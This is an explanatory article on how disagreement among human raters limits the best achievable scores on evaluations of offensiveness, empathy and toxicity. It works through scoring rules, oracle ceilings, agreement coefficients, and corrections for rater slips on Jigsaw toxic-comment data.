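# How human disagreement limits scores on evaluations of empathy, offensiveness and other social judgments

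## What it means for disagreement to limit a score

Developers test language models on social judgments by comparing a model's answers with those of people, called raters or annotators, who judged the same texts. The raters read a comment, a chatbot's reply or a short story and mark whether it is offensive, empathic, appropriate or morally wrong. The model's score measures how well its answers match theirs. A mismatch with the answer key on an arithmetic test normally means that the model made a mistake, but raters making social judgments often give different answers to the same text. No single answer can match all of them, so some measured error remains however much developers improve the model. How much remains depends on the raters and, less obviously, on the scoring rule.

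If six of ten raters call an online comment offensive and four call it inoffensive, the 60–40 split is the comment's label distribution, or soft label. The most common answer, "offensive", is its majority label.

Under random-rater scoring, the evaluator picks one of the ten raters at random and counts the model as right if it gives that rater's answer. Because six of the ten said "offensive", a model that always says "offensive" is right 60% of the time, which is the highest expected score possible. A model that imitates the group, by saying "offensive" in 60% of attempts and "inoffensive" in the rest, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

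Majority scoring compares the model with the majority label alone. "Offensive" now earns 100%, and the four dissenters drop out of the calculation.

In distribution scoring, the model predicts what share of raters chose each label, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the actual shares. If raters split 60–40, a model that predicts 60–40 is at distance zero, a perfect result. Some evaluators instead use cross-entropy, a penalty in bits that grows as the model gives less probability to the labels people chose. Its minimum is the entropy of the raters' own answers, so even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split has a penalty of 0.97 bits. A prediction of 50–50 has a penalty of 1.00 bits, and a prediction of 90–10 has a penalty of 1.42 bits because it gives far too much probability to the majority label, even though it identifies that label correctly.

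The best possible result on this one comment is therefore 60%, 100%, zero distance or 0.97 bits, depending on the scoring rule. The best score any model could reach is called the ceiling. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, states formally that a ceiling is meaningful only once the evaluator has fixed the scoring rule.

The 100% holds only for the ten votes already collected. A model has to predict the majority label from the text, and that label depends on who happened to vote. Suppose 60% of all eligible raters would call the comment offensive, but the evaluator asks only three. The chance that at least two of the three say "offensive" is about 65%, so a model that always gives the wider population's preferred answer would still be marked wrong on about a third of such comments. Majority scoring hides disagreement most completely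 when each item has many raters, but many datasets have only three to five.

### From one comment to a whole test

To find the ceiling for a whole test, researchers imagine an oracle: a model that knows the true label distribution of every item. Under random-rater scoring the oracle always gives the most common label, so its error on an item is 1 minus the largest label share. The average of that quantity over all items is the lowest reachable error. Here is the sum for an invented test of 1,000 comments with ten raters each:

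| Split among ten raters | Comments | Lowest error per comment | Expected mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 6–4 | 250 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 0.15 | 150 |

Now suppose a real model has an error of 0.25 on this test. Its irreducible share, the fraction of its error that no model working from the same text could remove, is 0.15 divided by 0.25, or 60%. A better model could remove the other 0.10.

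The irreducible share depends on both the model and the raters. On the same test, with the same ratings, a poor model with an error of 0.50 has an irreducible share of 30%, while the oracle's is 100%. A high share can therefore mean that the raters disagree a great deal or that the model is already good.

A model's score also depends on which comments it gets wrong. A model that misses 100 of the unanimous comments and gives the majority label everywhere else has an error of 0.25 under random-rater scoring. A second model that gets every clear comment right but sides with the minority on all 250 of the 6–4 comments does better, with an error of 0.20. Majority scoring reverses the order, because the first model is wrong on 10% of comments and the second on 25%. Anyone who cares about clear cases will prefer the second model. Majority scoring ranks it lower because it counts each 6–4 comment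 as a full error, even though four in ten raters agreed with the model.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the true shares. Three raters give only a rough estimate of them, and the estimated ceiling can vary widely depending on the statistical method.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Most datasets report inter-rater reliability, which measures how much raters agree on the same items, rather than a ceiling on scores. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters match. It overstates their agreement, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often match by chance.

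Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 comments, and each rates 70% of them offensive. If they judged independently at those rates, they would both call the same comment offensive 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both call it not offensive 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so their expected agreement by chance is 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

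*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes two extensions that matter for social judgments. Raters often score empathy or offensiveness on a scale, where ratings of 4 and 5 are a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa accounts for this by counting close ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing labels, and can use whatever measure of distance suits the scale, so it is often used for crowdsourced data in which no two people labelled the same set.

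These coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose two raters label 100 comments, each calling 95 inoffensive, and agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. James notes that skewed labels distort kappa in this way, and that there is no universal standard for the usual verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial". James also cautions against treating agreement as a hard limit on a model's performance. Kappa measures how well people agree with one another, which need not be close to how well the best possible model could agree with them.

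### From noise to information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argued that disagreement between raters carries information about the item they are labelling, which a majority vote throws away. The field had long treated a low kappa as a sign of poor instructions or careless raters, and responded by tightening the instructions and retraining the raters until they produced a single true label. The paper listed seven "myths" of human labelling, the first being that there is one truth. Its evidence came from medical text rather than social judgments. Raters chose which relation a sentence expressed between a class of drugs and a disease. Some chose "side effect" and others "cause", and both were sensible readings. On a clear sentence about antibiotics and typhus, the disagreement disappeared, which suggests that the amount of disagreement depended on the sentence as well as the raters.

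In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, it took about 15 raters per sentence for the spread of answers to become stable, several times as many as most datasets have. The argument that disagreement limits scores requires only that, on some items, a second answer is as defensible as the first. It does not need Aroyo and Welty's much broader conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which their experiments do not establish.

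A split among 15 people could still be noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). For each of about 500 pairs of sentences, they asked 50 raters how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each. If disagreement were noise around one true answer, the answers to each pair should form a single hump. The researchers set aside ten answers per pair and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several. They then checked which curve better predicted the answers they had set aside.

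Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a second cluster of substantial weight in the answers to 20% of the sentence pairs. Where the single-cluster and multi-cluster descriptions differed, the multi-cluster one generally predicted unseen answers better, which would not happen if the disagreement came from random mistakes. On most pairs, however, people's answers centered on one judgment. The study therefore supports a ceiling below 100% on a sizeable minority of items, but not the idea that everything is a matter of opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that evaluators should score models against the full distribution of answers.

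Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the now common term "human label variation" for differences in the labels people give the same item. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right, and distinguishes plausible variation from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank also pointed out that researchers were developing ways to train models on the full distribution of labels, but still mostly evaluating those models against a single label per item. Perspectivism extends this argument, holding that differing labels can each be valid and belong in data, training and evaluation.

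### Four sources of disagreement

Plank's distinction between variation and error is hard to apply because a label does not show why the annotator chose it. Researchers have classified the reasons for disagreement in several ways. Four sources of disagreement matter for interpreting a score.

- **Slips.** A rater misreads the text, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, give the example of a harmless tweet about art that somebody had marked offensive.
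- **Unclear instructions.** In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", is Berlin a place or an organisation? The example comes from Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*. Raters understand the sentence perfectly well, and one line in the guidelines would settle the matter.
- **Ambiguous items.** The text leaves out something that the rater needs. Whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and raters who cannot see the author have to guess.
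- **Stable differences of view.** The meaning is plain and people judge it differently, and would do so again next month. Khurana and colleagues offer "I hate boomers", where the dispute is whether boomers can be a target of hate speech at all.

The boomers example shows that the categories overlap. The annotators hold different views, but a guideline that listed the protected groups would settle which label to give. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note more generally that the same text can be clear under one wording of the task and ambiguous under another.

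Sandri and colleagues tried to count how often each source of disagreement occurs. A trained linguist read 2,574 tweets on which at least one of five raters had dissented about offensiveness, and assigned each a main cause. Subjectivity was the main cause for 1,699 tweets, about two-thirds. Ambiguity accounted for 503, missing information for 360 and sloppy work for 12. The last figure is probably low partly because quality control was strict when the dataset was made. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. A second linguist sorted a sample of 200, and the two linguists agreed with a kappa of 0.591.

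The two-thirds figure is somewhat doubtful because the linguist inferred personal bias from the tweets, for instance when the topic was divisive, without questioning the raters. The scheme also had no category for unclear instructions. Many of the tweets under "subjectivity" contained casual swearing, and the guidelines could have said whether that counts as offensive.

A more direct check is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 raters label 200 items from four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. The raters repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. On the 50 tweets rated for offensiveness, which came from the dataset that Sandri and colleagues used, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%, a gap of only about six percentage points.

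Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using such data to identify stable views. They classify an item as subjective if raters differ from one another but each stays consistent. Only 18% of the offensiveness items fit that description, far below the two-thirds that the linguist had found by reading them. The study was small and used items that had already caused high disagreement, so neither percentage describes offensive language in general. To test the method, two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, but their labels did not match the pattern of consistency. Nobody has a dependable way to tell which source of disagreement affects a given item.

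### Irreducible for whom

Under random-rater scoring, a slip lowers the ceiling exactly as much as a sincere difference of opinion, because a model cannot predict which rater will click the wrong button. But the evaluator can address slips by hiring more careful raters or asking again. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey on toxic comments, calls disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it stays. By that definition, the people who build the test can reduce much of the error that no model could remove.

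Disagreement is therefore irreducible only relative to a particular labelling setup. Inoshita ties the label distribution to the population of raters, their guidelines, the context in which they saw the text, and the set of labels on offer. Changing any of these can move the ceiling. In the earlier example, ten raters split 6–4 on whether a comment was offensive. If four of the six who said "offensive" had meant "mildly offensive", adding that label would make the split 4–4–2 and lower the best random-rater score from 60% to 40%, even though no rater's opinion had changed.

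Information about the raters can raise the highest achievable score. Suppose the ten raters form two groups of five, and everyone in the first group finds the comment offensive but only one person in the second does. A model given the drawn rater's group can answer "offensive" for the first group and "not offensive" for the second, and be right nine times in ten. The 60% ceiling still holds for models given only the text.

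Giving raters more context may not reduce their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a second study in which raters judged single words, then sentences, then sentences with a paragraph of context. The variance of the answers rose at each step, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge, but it counts against the assumption that raters disagree only because they lack context.

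Stricter instructions reduce disagreement, but Aroyo and Welty found that they did not improve the quality of the labels, because raters had to make choices they did not necessarily believe in. One set of guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Raters who follow the rule will agree, and a model can match them perfectly by giving an answer that most readers would call wrong.

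## Simulated raters: why agreement between two people is not the ceiling

Researchers often treat inter-rater reliability as the ceiling on a model's score, reasoning that a model cannot agree with a person more than two people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six papers that assert this, some by leading figures in language processing. None of the six cited a source, and a professional literature search service could not find one either. The belief still appears in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers who labelled the outcomes of research questions in astronomy and concludes that this number "caps everything".

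It need not. A model can agree with people considerably more than they agree with one another.

### Raters made of numbers

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* using simulated raters, whose behavior they could set exactly. Each item was a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Two raters answered yes or no to each item, and the probability of a yes rose with the number, from 50% at zero to 73% at one and 88% at two. Both raters had the same probability of answering yes to a given item, but their answers were drawn independently.

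Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the combined training labels and compared its test answers with each rater's. Over 100 repetitions, the raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model also scored higher on F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases (0.67 versus 0.58). So a model can agree with raters about twice as well as they agree with each other, even when their kappa is about as low as the one in the astronomy study.

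Raters this erratic are unusual, so a second experiment varied four things: how consistently the raters applied their rule, whether one said yes more readily than the other, whether they also used a second number that the model never saw, and whether the model's own answers were noisy. There were 54 combinations, each run 400 times, and the model had the higher F1 in 46 of the combinations. All eight exceptions involved the hidden number, and in seven of them the model was also noisy. The model still had the higher F1 in the combination that Richie and colleagues considered realistic, where the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a minor piece of their information.

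The researchers chose the settings for the hidden number so that both outcomes would occur, so the 46 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Real raters of offensive language draw on tone, slang and cultural references, and a model may miss far more of that information than the simulated one did. But a single fair counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agreement *must* cap a model.

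### Systems that had already passed the mark

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between their raters. The systems' tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records and catching stress errors by learners of German. The median system score was 0.84, compared with a median agreement of 0.75.

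These examples are harder to interpret than the simulations. Boguslav and Cohen mostly compare a system's F1 with its raters' agreement, and F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero. That is roughly true when raters mark phrases in a long document, but not when they choose between two labels. One of the systems detected deception in courtroom testimony, a task on which people had kappas between 0.01 and 0.20. Its answer key was whether the speaker had lied, so it beat people at detecting lies, which doesn't show that it could predict their opinions. Boguslav and Cohen were also looking for systems that scored above their raters' agreement. Across all the systems they analysed, the median score was 0.14 below that agreement.

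### Two noisy parties or one

On three hypothetical yes/no items, 100%, 80% and 60% of raters say yes. Two raters drawn at random agree on the 80% item 68% of the time, because both say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An oracle that knows the shares always answers yes on this item, so it matches a random rater 80% of the time.

| Raters who say yes | Two random raters agree | Oracle matches a random rater |
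|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Average | 73% | 80% |

When two people are compared, either may give an unusual answer. The oracle never does, so when it is compared with a person, only the person's answers are noisy.

The same holds for any split. If a share p of raters says yes, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Let M be the larger of p and 1−p. Replacing one factor in each square with M can't lower the sum, and it gives M × p + M × (1−p) = M, so the probability of agreement is at most M, the oracle's success rate. The two are equal only when the raters are unanimous or split exactly in half. The oracle's lead is widest on a 75–25 split, where it matches 75% of raters and two raters agree 62.5% of the time.

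Averaged over the items in Richie and colleagues' first experiment, these formulas predict a kappa of about 0.17 between raters and 0.35 for an oracle, so their small trained model had roughly reached the ceiling. The algebra also explains why the model's lead grew as the two raters' thresholds moved apart, which Richie and colleagues expected readers to find counterintuitive. If the raters say yes to an item with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference lowers their agreement with each other by (p₁−p₂)²/2 compared with two raters who share the average probability, but it doesn't lower the agreement between the raters and a model that takes the middle position.

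Two tests can have the same rater agreement but different ceilings. Suppose every item in one test splits 80–20. Raters agree 68% of the time and the oracle scores 80%. In another test, 36% of items are unanimous and the rest split 50–50. Raters also agree 68% of the time, but the oracle scores only 68%, because any answer to an evenly split item matches just half the raters. If yes and no are equally common overall, kappa is 0.36 in both tests. For yes/no items with an average agreement of A, the ceiling under random-rater scoring can be anywhere from A to (1 + √(2A−1))/2, and calculating it requires the label distribution of each item.

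### The version for rating scales

Empathy scores usually come on a scale, and researchers compare them by correlation. The relevant result is more than a century old. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, sets out the correction for unreliability that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

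Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, meaning differences in their true scores. For a single rater from an interchangeable group, it equals the correlation between two such raters. A perfect model correlates at 1 with the true scores, so if two raters correlate at 0.5, the model can correlate with either of them at up to √0.5, or about 0.71.

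Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters as kr / (1 + (k−1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. With r at 0.5 and five raters, the mean has a reliability of 2.5/3, or 0.83, and the limit for a perfect model rises to √0.83, or 0.91, even though the individual raters agree no better than before.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman–Brown formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared the means. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.57, and means of 13 ratings had 0.94. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability rises with the number of ratings. In the original data, the reliabilities were 0.59 for single ratings and 0.95 for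 the means, and the latter puts the limit for a model compared with the published means at about 0.97.

Researchers had assumed a much lower ceiling. Richie and colleagues recount that Hill, Reichart and Korhonen argued for their newer word-similarity test, *SimLex-999*, partly on the ground that models had already reached the agreement ceiling on older sets such as WordSim-353. On their page for the test, Hill and colleagues report that two raters correlate at 0.67 and suggest that it may be fairer to compare models with the correlation between one rater and the mean of the others, which is 0.78. That correlation is a good measure of how well a typical person predicts the group, but it is not a ceiling, because that person's own noise lowers it.

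*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the average correlation between a single rater and the pooled ratings as an upper bound for models. If five raters correlate with each other at 0.5, each correlates at 0.77 with a mean that includes their own score, while a perfect model could reach 0.91. The paper says models may exceed its bounds because the bounds are estimates, but a good enough model would exceed them even if they contained no estimation error.

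### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. The true score is the mean that all eligible raters would give, so "error" again includes sincere minority views as well as mistakes. If half of all raters score a joke 1 for cruelty and half score it 5, a large enough panel will produce a highly reliable mean of 3, even though no rater would give the joke that score.

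Raters from different groups are not interchangeable, so here too a model given a rater's group can beat the limit. A few careless raters lower the average correlation, so the formula sets the limit too low when an evaluator compares a model with the careful ones.

Dependence between raters can instead raise their agreement above any score a model could reach. Suppose two raters can see who posted a reclaimed slur, but a model sees only the words. The raters may agree on every post while the model has to guess. The hidden number had this effect in Richie and colleagues' eight exceptions. Raters can also share a mistake, such as scoring longer replies as more empathic, and the formula counts that mistake as part of the true score.

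Shared mistakes also make extra raters less useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs. Together, the ten provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges.

Even where the assumptions hold, small samples make the correction erratic. In one of Moss's examples, the observed correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, so the corrected value is 1.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, corrected estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

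### Models that "exceed human agreement"

A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may only be less noisy than one person. This could also apply to claims that LLMs rival experts at rating empathy. When people judge moral anecdotes, they score below the oracle, an estimate of the best score possible given how much raters disagree.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 managers and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score ten AI-written business decisions on four criteria. The judge correlated at 0.715 with the managers' mean, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158, and the paper concludes that the judge substantially exceeded the human benchmark. These correlations aren't directly comparable, because the first is with the mean of 16 people and the second is between individuals. If the managers were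 interchangeable, one manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, and a perfect judge at about 0.87 with the mean of all 16. The LLM probably did predict the group's scores better than a typical manager could, though the comparison used only 40 scores, and it had room to improve. It also scored about a point lower than the managers on a five-point scale, a difference that correlation doesn't measure.

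A noisy benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that LLM judges correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the mean of three human raters, and took this as a sign that the judges were following a pattern of their own. On one criterion, comprehensiveness, the human raters' alpha was 0.09. At that reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with the mean of the three raters.

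One way to separate a model's errors from the raters' disagreement is to look at the items on which raters were unanimous. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for a language-inference dataset with five labels per item. Across all items, Claude 3 Sonnet had an alpha of 0.72 with the human majority label, slightly higher than the 0.70 among the raters. On the 58% of items where all five raters agreed, its alpha was 0.83. The raters' alpha on those items is 1.00 by construction, so comparing it with the model's is not fair. But the model disagreed with all five raters on 11% of those items, which disagreement among the raters cannot explain.

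## Toxic comments: separating stable opinions from slips

Slips lower the best possible score under random-rater scoring, just as sincere minority opinions do. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to remove the slips from a dataset and work out the best possible score on the remaining opinions.

Gordon and colleagues' main example was a set of 1.8 million online comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten raters had judged whether each comment was toxic. Models came close to perfect scores against the majority labels, yet critics kept finding obvious mistakes in deployed moderation systems. Gordon and colleagues suspected that majority scoring hid part of the explanation. They did not think distribution scoring was enough either, because even if a model correctly predicts that 40% of readers find a comment toxic, the platform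 must still leave it up or take it down. They wanted to measure what share of people would agree with that decision, counting only people's stable opinions.

### Estimating how often raters slip

Gordon and colleagues define a rater's *primary label* as the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Any other answer is a flip, whether caused by a misclick, a misreading or a momentary change of mind.

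Nobody can ask a rater the same question a hundred times, but many datasets repeat some questions as attention checks. The Jigsaw data contains 100,696 repeated ratings. Suppose a rater flips with probability p each time, independently. On a yes/no question, the rater gives the same answer twice if neither answer is a flip, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are, which has probability p². The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore:

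r = 1 − [(1 − p)² + p²] = 2p − 2p²

Solving for p and taking the smaller root gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

A rater's primary label for a comment is the one they would give most often if asked repeatedly. A rater who departs from it 10% of the time will give different answers 18% of the time when asked twice, because either answer can be the departure. If the two answers differ 50% of the time, the rater chooses each label equally often and has no primary label.

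Few comments had enough repeat ratings to estimate p individually, so Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 bands by the share of raters who had said "toxic", and calculated r for each band. In the band just below 60%, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This gives a p of 0.176, meaning that more than one in six answers in that band differ from the rater's usual answer.

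The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Raters who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so slips look rarer than they are and the estimated ceiling is too low. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 relevant ones that reported self-agreement. Most repeated the items within a single session. Two studies that varied the time between answers found that raters were less consistent after longer intervals. Longer intervals also give people time to change their minds, so no interval isolates slips perfectly.

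### Sharpening a split vote

Suppose a share s of raters have "toxic" as their primary label. The observed toxic share will be s(1 − p) from those who answer as usual, plus (1 − s)p from the others who flip. Rearranging this gives the correction for two labels:

sharpened share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

With K labels, Gordon and colleagues assume that a flip is equally likely to land on any of the other labels. The formula then subtracts p/(K − 1) from the observed share and divides by 1 − Kp/(K − 1).

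Their worked example is a comment with six toxic votes and four non-toxic ones. With p at 0.176, the toxic share becomes (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 0.65, and the non-toxic share 0.35. The correction is small for raters who flip this often, because slips go in both directions and mostly cancel out when a vote is nearly even.

The paper instead gives 0.54 and 0.28, which are the correct shares multiplied by 1 − p, and classes the remaining 18% as "non-primary labels". To build the new test set, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels at random from the three categories and discard the non-primary ones, which keeps the ratio of toxic to non-toxic labels roughly right. As described, the procedure also leaves contested comments with slightly fewer labels than clear ones, so clear comments count slightly more in the final score.

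Lopsided votes change more. If one rater in ten dissents and raters flip from their primary label 12% of the time (p = 12%), the formula gives the dissenting side a negative share, which the method sets to zero, treating the comment as unanimous. That is reasonable on average, since ten people with the same primary label would typically produce about one stray vote at that rate. But the correction would also discard the vote of a rater who dissented because only they recognised an obscure slur.

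### The oracle's scores

Toxicity classifiers usually produce a graded score rather than a yes or no, and researchers often evaluate them by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The measure suits data where most comments are harmless, because a model that never flagged anything would have high accuracy but a ROC AUC of only 0.5.

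Gordon and colleagues built an oracle that gives the majority label for every item, so it gets a perfect score under majority scoring. They then scored it against labels drawn from the sharpened shares, for the Jigsaw comments and four other datasets: 50 news articles rated for credibility, web pages rated for adult content, sentences in which raters chose the meaning of a word, and CIFAR-10h, which contains small photographs of things such as cats and cars.

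Three of the datasets had no repeated questions, so for these the researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from recommender systems that predicts a person's answer from those of people who tend to answer similarly. They treated its prediction errors as flips.

| Task | Measure | Labels as collected | Slips removed, from repeated answers | Slips removed, from SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
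| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.806 |
| News credibility | Accuracy | 49.1% | – | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | – | 99.7% |
| Photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | – | 91.1% |

On toxic comments, the oracle's score falls from 1.0 to 0.697 when it is measured against individual people's answers. Slips explain only part of the fall. Removing the slips estimated from repeated answers raises the score to 0.734, which recovers about an eighth of the loss. Removing those estimated by SVD recovers more than a third. On adult content, repeated answers suggest that almost all the disagreement comes from stable opinions.

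The results depend on how slips are estimated. Gordon and colleagues calculated how much their toxicity results might vary because of the limited number of repeated ratings. The range for precision was only 0.773 to 0.781, but switching to SVD raised precision to 0.806.

The SVD estimates look too high. For adult content, the average flip probability is 22.6% with SVD, compared with 5.4% when estimated from repeated answers. For word senses, the SVD average is 10%, although raters departed from the majority label only 1.3% of the time. Unless that average gives rare, contested groups of items as much weight as common, clear ones, it implies far more slips than there were disagreements. The credibility result is the least certain in the table because it relies only on SVD and covers just 50 articles.

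Gordon and colleagues conclude that performance on social tasks cannot come close to what is possible on classic tasks such as image recognition. The adult-content and credibility results support this, but the toxicity figure is on a different scale from the rest. The oracle's published toxicity scores imply that it would match about 90% of individual labels, about the same as for photographs, though most of those matches are on comments that hardly anyone finds toxic.

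The oracle's recall is more informative. Recall is the share of toxic labels that a model catches, and the oracle's is 0.494. Even after the correction for slips, slightly more than half of the raters' "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority considered acceptable. If a platform always followed the majority, just over half of individual readers' objections would therefore be to comments it left up.

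Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model, built on a popular design from a public competition on the Jigsaw data. When they scored it against the sharpened labels instead of the majority labels, its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.827 to 0.499.

### Checking the method on raters who answered three times

Some Jigsaw raters had judged the same comment at least three times. This gave Gordon and colleagues 2,662 cases, across 577 comments, where they could use a rater's most common answer as the primary label. They compared this near-ideal test set with an ordinary one that had one random answer from each rater, then checked whether their correction moved the ordinary set closer to the near-ideal one.

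The correction moved the oracle's scores only part of the way to their values on the ideal set, closing 27.4% of the gap in accuracy and 35.5% of the gap in ROC AUC. The K-L divergence between the two sets' label shares, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

The estimate of the flip probability itself was good. Repeated answers gave 0.112 and SVD gave 0.136, against an observed 0.101. The observed figure is probably a little low, because when a rater slips on two answers out of three, the slip looks like their primary label. If every rater had answered exactly three times, an observed rate of 0.101 would mean a true rate of about 0.114, close to the estimate from repeated answers. This suggests that the weak point is the next step, which applies one average flip probability to every comment in a band and every rater who judged it.

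The test cannot show whether the primary labels are the raters' considered opinions, because a rater who misunderstands a piece of slang will misjudge the comment all three times.

### Could a model beat the oracle?

Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the "highest possible scores" for any classifier. This is true for accuracy, as long as the shares are correct and the model sees only the text. The limit does not apply to jury learning, a later method that predicts individual raters' answers, because it also uses information about who is judging.

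The claim is wrong for ROC AUC because the oracle gives only yes/no answers. For example, if three comments have five raters each and toxic shares of 0%, 40% and 100%, there are seven toxic labels and eight non-toxic ones, which makes 56 pairs to compare. The oracle's answers are no, no and yes. The five toxic labels on the third comment rank above all eight non-toxic labels, which gives 40 points. The two toxic labels on the second comment tie with all eight, and each tie counts as half a point, which adds 8. The ROC AUC is 48 out of 56, or 0.86.

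If a model instead ranks the comments by their share of toxic labels, the third comment still earns 40 points. The two toxic labels on the second comment now rank above the five non-toxic labels on the first, for 10 points, and tie with the three non-toxic labels on their own comment, for 3. The total is 53 out of 56, or 0.95. The model uses no more information about the raters than the oracle does, but it places the contested comment between the two clear ones, whereas the oracle treats it as equal to the comment that nobody found toxic.

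The real model scores 0.726 and the oracle 0.734, so the oracle's error is about 97% of the model's (0.266 / 0.274). The irreducible share of the model's error is lower than that, because the two scores come from different kinds of answer. The oracle answers yes or no, while the model's 0.726 presumably comes from graded scores. Its original 0.973 must have, since yes/no answers with a recall of 0.827 can have a ROC AUC of at most about 0.91. A fair comparison would need an oracle that also gives graded scores. Gordon and colleagues did not compute one, so how far the irreducible share falls below 97% is unknown.

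The oracle's recall is not an upper limit either. The real model's recall is slightly higher (0.499 versus 0.494), and a model that labeled every comment toxic would have a recall of 1.

To reach the higher ROC AUC, a model has to estimate how contested each comment is, and models do not always do this accurately. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 comments from the same collection. The model's uncertainty about whether a comment was toxic was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed (a rank correlation of −0.04). When it put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called the comment toxic. Its uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, gave a signal that correlated with disagreement at 0.60. Specialised toxicity classifiers did not need the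 extra questions, because their ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement.

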